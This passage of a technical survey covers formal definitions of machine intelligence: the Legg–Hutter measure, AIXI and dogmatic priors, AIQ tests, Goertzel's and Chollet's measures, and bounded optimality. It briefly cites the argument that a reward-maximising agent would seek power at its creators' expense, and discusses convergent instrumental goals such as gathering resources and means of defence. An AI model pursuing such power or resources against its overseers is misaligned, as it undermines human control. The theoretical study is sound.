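The specialist comes out slightly ahead, although the generalist has the higher plain average (0.73 against 0.4). Half of the possible weight lies on A, so doing well there makes up for doing badly almost everywhere else. But if we add a fourth environment with weight 1/16, in which the specialist scores 0 and the generalist 0.9, the generalist moves ahead with a weighted total of 0.59. The full measure includes infinitely many such environments, so a ranking based on the first few may change once the rest are included.

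*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), a paper on comparing machine-learning systems across many tasks, objects that the measure may put too much weight on the simplest tasks. An environment with a 100-bit program can add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, to any agent's score, so even a large improvement in that environment would barely change the total.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a short program can define a hard task. A program that plays perfect Go by searching every possible continuation is short, though no computer could finish running it. Conversely, a complex environment can be trivially easy. Legg and Hutter describe one full of intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of hypotheses about the world, not the simplicity of good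 strategies.

### How simple agents rank

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, so Legg and Hutter rank agents by reasoning about how they would score. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Its score is still above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. An agent that tried to fail would score even lower.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low. It excels at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

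They rank a very basic learner above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average, and otherwise it acts at random. Two small games show what it lacks:

- **Alternation.** The agent can go up or down, and earns a reward only when its action differs from the previous one. The basic learner keeps no record of its previous action and can't discover this. A learner whose table covers the last two steps can.
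- **The slide.** The agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next step for a larger one. A climb and a slide together earn more than five times as much as two rests, but a learner that considers only the next reward will rest. One that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb.

Each improved learner can exploit everything its predecessor could and more, so Legg and Hutter conclude that it has a higher Υ. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because extra learning can hurt in particular environments. The alternation game is an example. The basic learner keeps repeating the first action that earned it a reward, and repetition earns nothing in this game. If its averages start at zero and it breaks ties at random, it collects about 36% of the available reward, whereas random action collects 50%. The ranking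 therefore requires that environments where learning hurts carry less weight than those where it helps. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that more complex agents are usually hard to rank by theory. They also don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Legg and Hutter's measure would give a gigantic look-up table of good answers the same score as a clever algorithm that gave the same answers. The philosopher Ned Block had used such a table to argue that a machine can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this because they aim to measure how well something works. They leave efficiency out for a similar reason. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead anyone to call it more intelligent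 than the person.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The policy that maximises Υ is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined several years before the measure. It starts by giving every computable environment its weight under the universal prior. After each observation it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected total future reward for each available action, averaging over the environments with their current weights and assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. It takes the action with the highest total.

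Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, and the agent may open only one. The environment with the prize on the left has weight 1/2, the one with the prize on the right has weight 1/4, and the agent has seen nothing so far that distinguishes them. Opening the left box contributes ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 to the score and opening the right box contributes 0.25, so AIXI opens the left one.

Now suppose the agent may look inside first, but looking reduces its reward by 0.1. It then always finds the prize and keeps 0.9 of it, which contributes ¾ × 0.9 = 0.675, so AIXI looks. If looking reduces the reward by 0.4, the contribution is ¾ × 0.6 = 0.45, and AIXI opens the left box without looking. AIXI explores exactly when the information increases its expected reward by more than looking reduces it, so its designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for curiosity.

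AIXI is therefore ideal under this definition in the sense that it attains the maximum weighted sum of scores across environments, but it doesn't attain the maximum score in every environment. If looking is impossible and the prize is on the right, AIXI gets nothing, while an agent that always opens the right box gets everything. An agent told where the prize was would contribute 0.75, but AIXI's 0.5 is the best that a policy starting without this knowledge can do. The maximum of the weighted sum is generally lower than the weighted sum of the maxima for each environment.

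Legg and Hutter also cite a result that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this. The guarantee does not cover the boxes, because the first mistake is final and no single policy is optimal for both positions of the prize. Convergence also does not limit how much reward AIXI loses while it is learning.

AIXI scores highest on Υ because of how Legg and Hutter built the scale. Hutter had constructed an ordering of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and they derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's top score therefore isn't independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. AIXI is also guaranteed to come top only relative to a chosen reference machine, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculations.

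### From rewards to utility functions

AIXI pursues whatever the environment rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter do this partly for safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably seek power to secure the signal, even at its creators' expense. They want a version whose goal a user can specify.

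Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that may press a button once, at any step, and gets 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 10 yields 0.9, pressing at step 100 yields 0.99, and never pressing yields 0. Whichever step the agent chooses, pressing one step later would yield more, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that the utilities still possible for a history's continuations must converge to a single value as the history gets longer. The button violates this requirement because the agent's final utility could still be 0 or almost 1, however long it has waited. They prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions.

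A second difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing observations but keep running, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The usual formula for rewards fits this interpretation, since it counts the rewards the agent collected before then. A general utility function must explicitly assign a value to a history that ends early. One can also interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. For this case, Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule that evaluates each policy by the worst continuation that is still possible.

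Whether the missing probability is read as death or as ignorance can reverse a decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end is death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the end is ignorance, the worst the agent can expect afterwards is 1 per step, because the example allows no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so an agent following the rule takes the risk, even though the rule is meant to be cautious. The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, as in the standard set-up. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they add that ignorance alone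 doesn't justify assuming the worst.

This work extends the agent, not the intelligence score. Goals vary in Υ because each environment has its own rewards. Averaging over environments with a fixed utility function measures competence at a single goal under many conditions. Measuring general intelligence would also require averaging over utility functions, which requires a second set of weights.

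### Estimating the score by sampling programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ). The test generates programs at random, bit by bit, so a given program of n bits appears with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Short programs therefore appear more often in the right proportion, and a plain average of the agent's results replaces the weighted sum, so the weights don't have to be calculated. If several programs specify the same environment, all of them count, not just the shortest.

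Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, since one can't tell in general whether a program will stop. They also replaced the limit on total reward with trials of fixed length, because they couldn't check whether a program respected the limit. A random bit determined whether to reverse the signs of a program's rewards. This gives random action an average reward of zero, a baseline that Υ lacks.

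Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which chooses every action by chance.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier steps.
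5. HLQ(λ), which in addition adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. It also held in shorter trials, except that MC-AIXI lost ground because its more complex model took longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Legg and Veness note that such experiments cannot confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The experiments show only that the theory gives sensible results when approximated, meaning that the agents Legg and Veness already thought more intelligent scored higher.

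Sampling also limits how fine a difference the test can detect. Even if the specialist and the generalist in the table above were compared on 10,000 randomly drawn environments, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.006, roughly half the true difference of 0.0125. Legg and Veness used several statistical techniques to reduce such errors, including one that moved sampling away from very short programs. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Those with fewer than five produced dull environments, while many with about thirty seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

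*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes changing the intelligence measure to use a computable form of complexity that penalises environments for heavy computation, and to account for the resources an agent uses. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ experiments. The results matched the originals well for the four simpler learning agents but differed for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions also affected the results somewhat, contrary to what Legg and Veness had reported. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suspected that its environments might not be complex enough.

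In a survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) still called AIQ the most suitable practical test then available. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) applied the test to an agent that uses a neural network. The work continues, but on agents far simpler than the large language models that people now discuss as candidates for general intelligence.

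### The measure as a scale for advanced AI

Universal intelligence now serves mostly as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it to discuss what might follow human-level AI. The report places three kinds of system on one continuum. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a rough threshold for ASI, the report suggests beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, which real systems can approach but never reach.

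Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They use it to rank agents and set an upper limit, but they define AGI and ASI by comparison with people. Defining them by score would be hard because nobody knows where a human falls on the scale. The scale supports their claim that nothing in the theory singles out the human level as a stopping point. It can't show how far above that level a real system could get, or how much computation each further step would take.

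They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts without data, so its counterpart is the model's architecture and training procedure. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

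The range of all computable environments may be too wide for judging systems that people intend to use in this world. Genewein and colleagues suggest one could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that keeps every task but gives more probability to those that matter to people.

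## How the choice of environments and weights changes the score

The universal score gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), and K has a value only relative to a reference machine. In the toy case with three environments, the specialist beat the generalist by 0.55 to 0.5375 because environment A had the shortest program. Suppose another machine has a one-bit program for C, a two-bit program for B and a three-bit program for A. Neither agent behaves any differently, but the ranking flips:

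| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **New weighted sum** | | | **0.175** | **0.725** |

No program's length changed by more than two bits. A change that small hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string, but here each extra bit halves a weight and each bit removed doubles it. A's weight fell by a factor of four and C's rose by a factor of four, so A went from four times the weight of C to a quarter of it. Adding more environments doesn't dilute the effect, because the shortest programs keep most of the weight. An interpreter that runs one practical programming language in another usually takes tens of thousands of bits or more, so complexities on two machines can be equal "up to a constant" while the weights differ enormously.

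Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected, but did not prove, that the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and that natural choices of machine would hardly change the ranking of their basic learners.

### Dogmatic priors

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure with discounted rewards, scaled so that a policy's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1. Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, for example "do nothing". They build it in three steps:

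1. Take an ordinary universal prior and average the predictions of all environments by their weights. The result is the *mixture* from which AIXI normally predicts.
2. Define a trap. While the agent follows the chosen policy, the trap produces observations and rewards exactly as the ordinary mixture would. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Give the trap a weight of ½ and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

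The result still counts as a universal prior, since every environment in the class keeps a positive weight.

Let ε be 0.1. The trap then has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Suppose the agent has done nothing so far and expects a value of 0.3 if it continues to do nothing. If it acts, it expects hell with probability 91%. Even if it would get the maximum reward otherwise, acting is worth at most about 0.09, so it does nothing. The same calculation applies at the next step, because the trap and the ordinary mixture predicted everything the agent has seen equally well, and Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent could find out whether the trap is real only by acting, which it never considers worth the risk. The guarantee holds as long as the agent expects more than ε from following the policy. If it expects less, it may deviate, because it has little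 to lose.

A pure predictor eventually overcomes a bad prior because it sees what happens next whatever it forecast, and changing the machine adds only a constant to the bound on its errors. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Even under a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what rewards another policy would have produced.

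The damage shows up in very simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. Given a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something. AIXI predicts sequences well again if it cares only about the next reward, because threats about later rewards then don't affect its choices.

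### What this does to the scores

AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. If they use different ones, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter show this by taking a computable policy that scores near the minimum and giving AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which makes it follow that policy.

A different choice of weights can also give AIXI a low score without any change to AIXI itself. Suppose an environment with weight 0.999 sends the agent to hell (a reward of 0 for ever) if it takes AIXI's first action, and to heaven (a reward of 1 for ever) if it takes any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any chosen margin, every computable policy, even "do nothing", comes within that margin of the top score on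 some machine.

If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, there is a machine on which all policies score the same. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of ten steps, this machine includes 1,024 equally weighted versions of every environment, one for each possible set of steps at which the two actions are swapped. Both actions then have the same expected total reward at every step, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

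A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition uses no weights and no machine. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too. Suppose a rival does better than policy π in some environment. Then the two must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. The environment needs to contain only one history and one action, so it is computable even if π isn't.

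The convergence result that Legg and Hutter cited for AIXI doesn't help either, because it doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. The agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, has a guarantee that holds on every machine: its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero. But the guarantee compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable pit satisfies it by doing as well as possible there. BayesExp must also try actions to which it assigns a very high probability of disaster.

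### Whether a better choice of machine would help

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but excluding such machines would require a definition of "natural", which is hard to give. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable distribution over machines from a process in which they simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, but the process has no such distribution.

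Another suggestion is to admit a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The standard machine must still be chosen, and the rule may not exclude the bad cases. Leike and Hutter estimate that a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to specify.

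*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a desirable property of a machine. Roughly, if an agent mistakes every reward for a punishment and every punishment for a reward, its score should change sign. An agent that ignores its rewards acts the same way after the swap, so its score must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. An agent that does nothing can therefore no longer rank highest. Symmetry constrains the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards much less. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that no class of machines suitable for induction can permit arbitrary weights, which rules out some classes but doesn't identify a suitable one.

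People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends this for prediction, with a machine chosen so that the interpreters people need are all short. Everyone may then write programs in their favourite language, and the exact choice matters little. For an intelligence score, Legg and Veness fixed BF as the language of their test. Agreeing on such a choice would make results comparable, but it wouldn't show that the agreed ranking is the right one.

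A stricter rule is to assert only what holds on every machine, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as the normal practice in algorithmic information theory. Some claims about agents meet this standard. For example, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that under a prior favouring simple universes, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. But rankings of deterministic policies depend on the machine. If two such policies ever act differently at a point where rewards still count, one machine can put nearly all its weight on an environment that rewards the first policy's action, and another can do the same for the second's, so neither policy ranks higher on every machine.

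Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) goes further and argues that the intelligence of software is subjective, because a program's performance depends on whatever interprets it. The relative reading seems right, and it limits the measure less than one might fear. Normalised scores are also meaningless without a stated baseline, and people use them all the time. The bad priors were mostly constructed deliberately, and nobody would pick one by accident for a practical test. The relative reading does rule out using the formula to settle a dispute between people who favour different weights. Vanessa Kosoy claims to avoid machine dependence with a different measure, which compares the complexity of a policy with that of its goal.

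### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Choosing a machine doesn't explain why simplicity should count at all. Dominitz and Manski (2025) say in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that simple and complex things exist together, since particles make up galaxies and individuals make up nations. There are good arguments in machine learning for preferring simple hypotheses, but these concern computation and reliable generalisation and don't assume that the truth is simple.

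Giving simpler environments more weight is partly justified. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, while infinitely many need longer ones. If the weights are positive and add up to at most 1, all but finitely many environments must weigh less than any particular simple one, so weights must eventually decline as complexity grows. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with every extra bit of program length, and it allows any finite set of complicated environments to have the largest weights.

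The economists Dominitz and Manski also question the use of an average. Decision theory includes several rules for choosing under uncertainty, none of which is singled out as the most intelligent. One is to maximise expected utility. Another, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one in each environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the toy case, the specialist's worst result is 0 and the generalist's is 0.4. The specialist's largest shortfall is 0.9, in C, and the generalist's is 0.6, in A. Maximin and minimax regret therefore both select the generalist, and neither requires weights.

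These rules fail when applied to all computable environments. Every policy gets 0 in hell, so maximin ranks all policies equally. For any deterministic policy there is also an environment where its first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven, so its largest regret is always 1. Someone has to narrow the set of environments first, and Dominitz and Manski suggest regarding intelligence as the ability to specify a realistic set, one that neither assumes more than the evidence supports nor discards credible information. They admit that this shifts the vagueness of "intelligence" to the words "realistic" and "credible". The idea still helps diagnose failures. A dogmatic AIXI, for example, fails because it takes an unfounded threat too seriously.

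### Whose goal counts

The universal score also depends on a reward that comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter considered putting the reward inside, as pain is inside a person, but an agent with full control of its reward could give itself the maximum. They thought the more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but for convenience they made this system part of the environment.

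This works for an agent that pursues the reward. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ignores the reward signal, gets a low score however good it is at making them. The score measures success at assigned goals, which is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how effectively such a machine would achieve its own goal.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition, including reward optimisation, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Chen judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Definitions judged this way are more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. Chen regards words like "broad" and "complex" as inexact because people can interpret them as they please. The phrase "wide range of environments"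 in Legg and Hutter's informal definition is inexact for the same reason, and their formula makes it exact only once someone has specified the reference machine.

Chen favours definitions based on prediction but finds that they don't explain how a prediction leads to a benefit. For example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can forecast its own meagre rewards accurately and never improve on them. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to gain from those predictions. This improves on prediction alone, but calculating a score would still require specifying which futures count and what counts as a gain.

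### Choosing the environments and goals openly

Ben Goertzel's *pragmatic general intelligence* keeps the weighted sum but lets the user supply the weights. In simplified form,

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g,

where ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment, and V is how well the policy achieves the goal there. Suppose a mouse scores 0.9 at finding cheese and 0.3 at hiding from cats. In a house without a cat only cheese matters, and in a house with a cat the two goals matter equally, so the mouse scores 0.9 in the first kind of house and 0.6 in the second. If one house in five has a cat, its pragmatic general intelligence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If four in five have one, it is 0.66. The result depends on the weights as much as ever, but anyone can see the assumption and dispute it with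 a count of cats. A variant also takes into account the computing resources that the agent uses.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) treats intelligence as open-ended and skill at achieving goals as one aspect of it, alongside others such as joy, growth and choice. On this view, a score for achieving goals doesn't measure the whole of intelligence.

José Hernández-Orallo had meanwhile approached the problem by designing test questions. In his C-Test, the subject gives the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). He chose series whose simplest explanation is much simpler than any alternative. If it is 20 bits shorter, a change of machine that alters the length of each explanation by only a few bits can't change the correct answer. The test gave plausible results with humans, but the subject only has to recognise patterns and never acts on anything.

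Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, extended the approach to environments in which the agent acts. They use a computable measure of complexity that takes running time into account. They use only environments that are balanced, so that random action earns zero on average, and always sensitive to the agent's actions, so that no mistake makes all later choices irrelevant. The test gets harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, and the tester can stop at any moment and get an estimate.

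The sensitivity requirement excludes heaven and hell, so the threat of hell no longer stops a dogmatic AIXI from deviating from its prescribed policy. An agent can now deviate, observe the result and recover. However, the weights can still favour a particular policy π. For example, an environment with two actions could pay +1 whenever the agent does what π would do and −1 whenever it doesn't. This environment is balanced and always sensitive, but a machine that gives it a large enough weight will rank π near the top. The requirement also excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, even though the real world contains such mistakes and avoiding them is part of being intelligent.

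### Measuring how efficiently an agent learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to scoring skill alone, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with huge amounts of training. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. In outline, each task on which the system reaches a required level of skill contributes

value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

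and the measure averages this over a chosen set of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that one can't get from the best short solution to the training examples. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. Experience is the relevant information it received during training, on the same scale.

On a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, a system that needed 0.2 of prior knowledge and 0.2 of experience scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One that reached the same skill with 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A look-up table that held the complete solution from the start scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. Legg and Hutter's measure would give all three the same score if they behaved identically during the test. It gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly during the test, but it does not account for the prior knowledge or experience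 they had beforehand.

Chollet also defines "share of the solution" by program length, so his measure is uncomputable and depends on which machine runs the programs. The dependence is milder than in the universal score because the lengths appear in ratios instead of exponents. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters if a solution takes 10,000 bits. The choice of tasks and their values matters most, and Chollet deliberately ties it to human abilities. His ARC puzzles are likewise meant to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and the idea of an object. But the percentage of puzzles that a system solves measures skill. Calculating Chollet's quantity from it would require knowing how much of the system's training was relevant, which is very hard to estimate for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

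### Scoring what almost any goal requires

Machines with very different final goals would still benefit from many of the same intermediate goals, such as getting energy, materials and the means to defend themselves. Writers on AI call these *convergent instrumental goals*. Another proposal is to call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples could then get equally high scores, and nobody would have to decide which product is better.

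An agent that wants to die as soon as possible has no use for energy, so it scores badly even if it is very good at achieving that goal. A very impatient agent also scores badly, because it takes small rewards now instead of building up resources. Critics of the proposal add that gathering resources makes sense only over several moves. An agent answering a single mathematics question has no chance to accumulate resources, yet some systems are plainly better at it than others. This suggests that pursuing instrumental goals is a sign of intelligence in long tasks but a poor definition of intelligence in general.

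Deciding what is useful for "almost any goal" also requires weights, because one has to assign probabilities to goals, and those probabilities depend on how one describes the goals. Goals that look typical when stated in terms of quantum physics can look like oddly specific demands for certain arrangements of matter when stated in terms of Newtonian physics. Energy is probably useful under any sensible description. A quantum computer is useful to many agents that know quantum physics, but an agent that believes in Newtonian physics would build one only if it happened to want that particular arrangement of matter.

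## Ideal performance when computation is limited

The ideals described so far ignore how long an agent takes to choose an action. A machine that tried to do AIXI's calculation would never take its first action. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose the game by running out of time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that designers should not aim for a standard that no machine can meet.

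Ideal performance can be defined by three different standards. *Perfect rationality* requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, as if thinking took no time. *Metalevel rationality* requires it to choose, for each decision, the combination of deliberation and action that does best after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. *Bounded optimality* requires it to run the best program that a given machine can run.

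Russell and Subramanian's running example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Here is a made-up version. Half the addresses are typed and half are handwritten. A letter in the right bin is worth 1, a letter in the wrong bin is worth 0, and each second of thinking costs 0.1. The machine can run three programs:

| Program | Net score, typed | Net score, handwritten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
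| Careful: reads for 6 seconds, always right | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quick: reads for 1 second, right on 90% of typed and 30% of handwritten letters | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Switching: takes 3 seconds to tell the two kinds apart, then reads typed letters quickly and handwritten ones carefully | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.3 |

The careful program is best under perfect rationality because it always ends up with the right bin. A perfectly rational sorter would choose that bin instantly and score 1, but no program here can do that. Switching is best under metalevel rationality because it uses the better method for each letter, quick reading for typed ones and careful reading for handwritten ones, which gives an average score of 0.6. But this average leaves out the 3 seconds it takes to find out which kind of letter has arrived, and switching is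 the worst of the three programs when that time is included. The quick program is best under bounded optimality, which counts everything the machine does.

If the machine were ten times faster, the careful program would score 0.94, the quick one 0.59 and the switching one 0.885. The careful program would then be best by all three standards. The standards give different answers only when the penalty for computing time is large relative to the value of the outcome.

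### The best program for a machine

Formally, a perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility over all functions from observations to actions. A bounded-optimal agent maximises it over programs:

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run and V is the expected utility of running l on M, averaged over a set of environments E. A best program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes the change as a shift from judging individual actions or computations to judging entire programs.

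Bounded optimality is one way to define which policies an agent could have followed. Goodwin fixed the agent's body and let the controller vary freely, whereas Russell and Subramanian also fixed the controller's hardware. That still allows a much wider class of policies than the one Everitt and colleagues used for language models. The best program for a model's chips might perform far better than the model does even when trying its hardest. Falling short of bounded optimality is therefore a fault in the design and doesn't show a lack of effort.

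Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for simple agents. Each agent has a set of decision rules with known running times and qualities. A rule's quality is the expected utility of the action it recommends. The agent runs rules in a fixed order and takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If utility instead falls by a constant amount each second, the best program runs only the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost while it runs.

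When the deadline is unknown, it can be worth running several rules in sequence. In one example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected quality is 0.21. If the 2-second rule runs first and then the 5-second rule, the deadline falls between their finishing times with probability 0.5 and after both with probability 0.3, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second rule alone does equally well here. In a simulated mail sorter, however, the best sequence of neural networks beat the best single network by about 7% at the letter rate that suited both, with no extra hardware.

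Because the exact optimum may change with every small change to the machine, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser, *asymptotic* version. A program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case results are at least as good as those of any program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They also show how to build a program that qualifies whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, a machine four times faster would run the 2-second rule twice and then finish the 7-second rule after 2.75 seconds. At every possible deadline, its answer would be at least as good as any the slower machine could have.

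Bounded optimality doesn't require an agent to compute instantly, which is impossible, but a designer still has to supply the utility function and the probabilities of the environments. Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as a goal for agent design, objects that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect. He adds that the designer's search for the best program is typically intractable even when the problems are known.

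### Dividing success by effort

Another approach is to keep an intelligence score and reduce it for agents that use a lot of computation. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, which divides an agent's success by its computational effort. In simplified form,

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g) · η(Q)/Q, summed over environments μ, goals g and amounts of effort Q.

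The weights ν and γ and the success V are the same as in his basic measure. Q is a positive number that combines time, memory and energy, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount.

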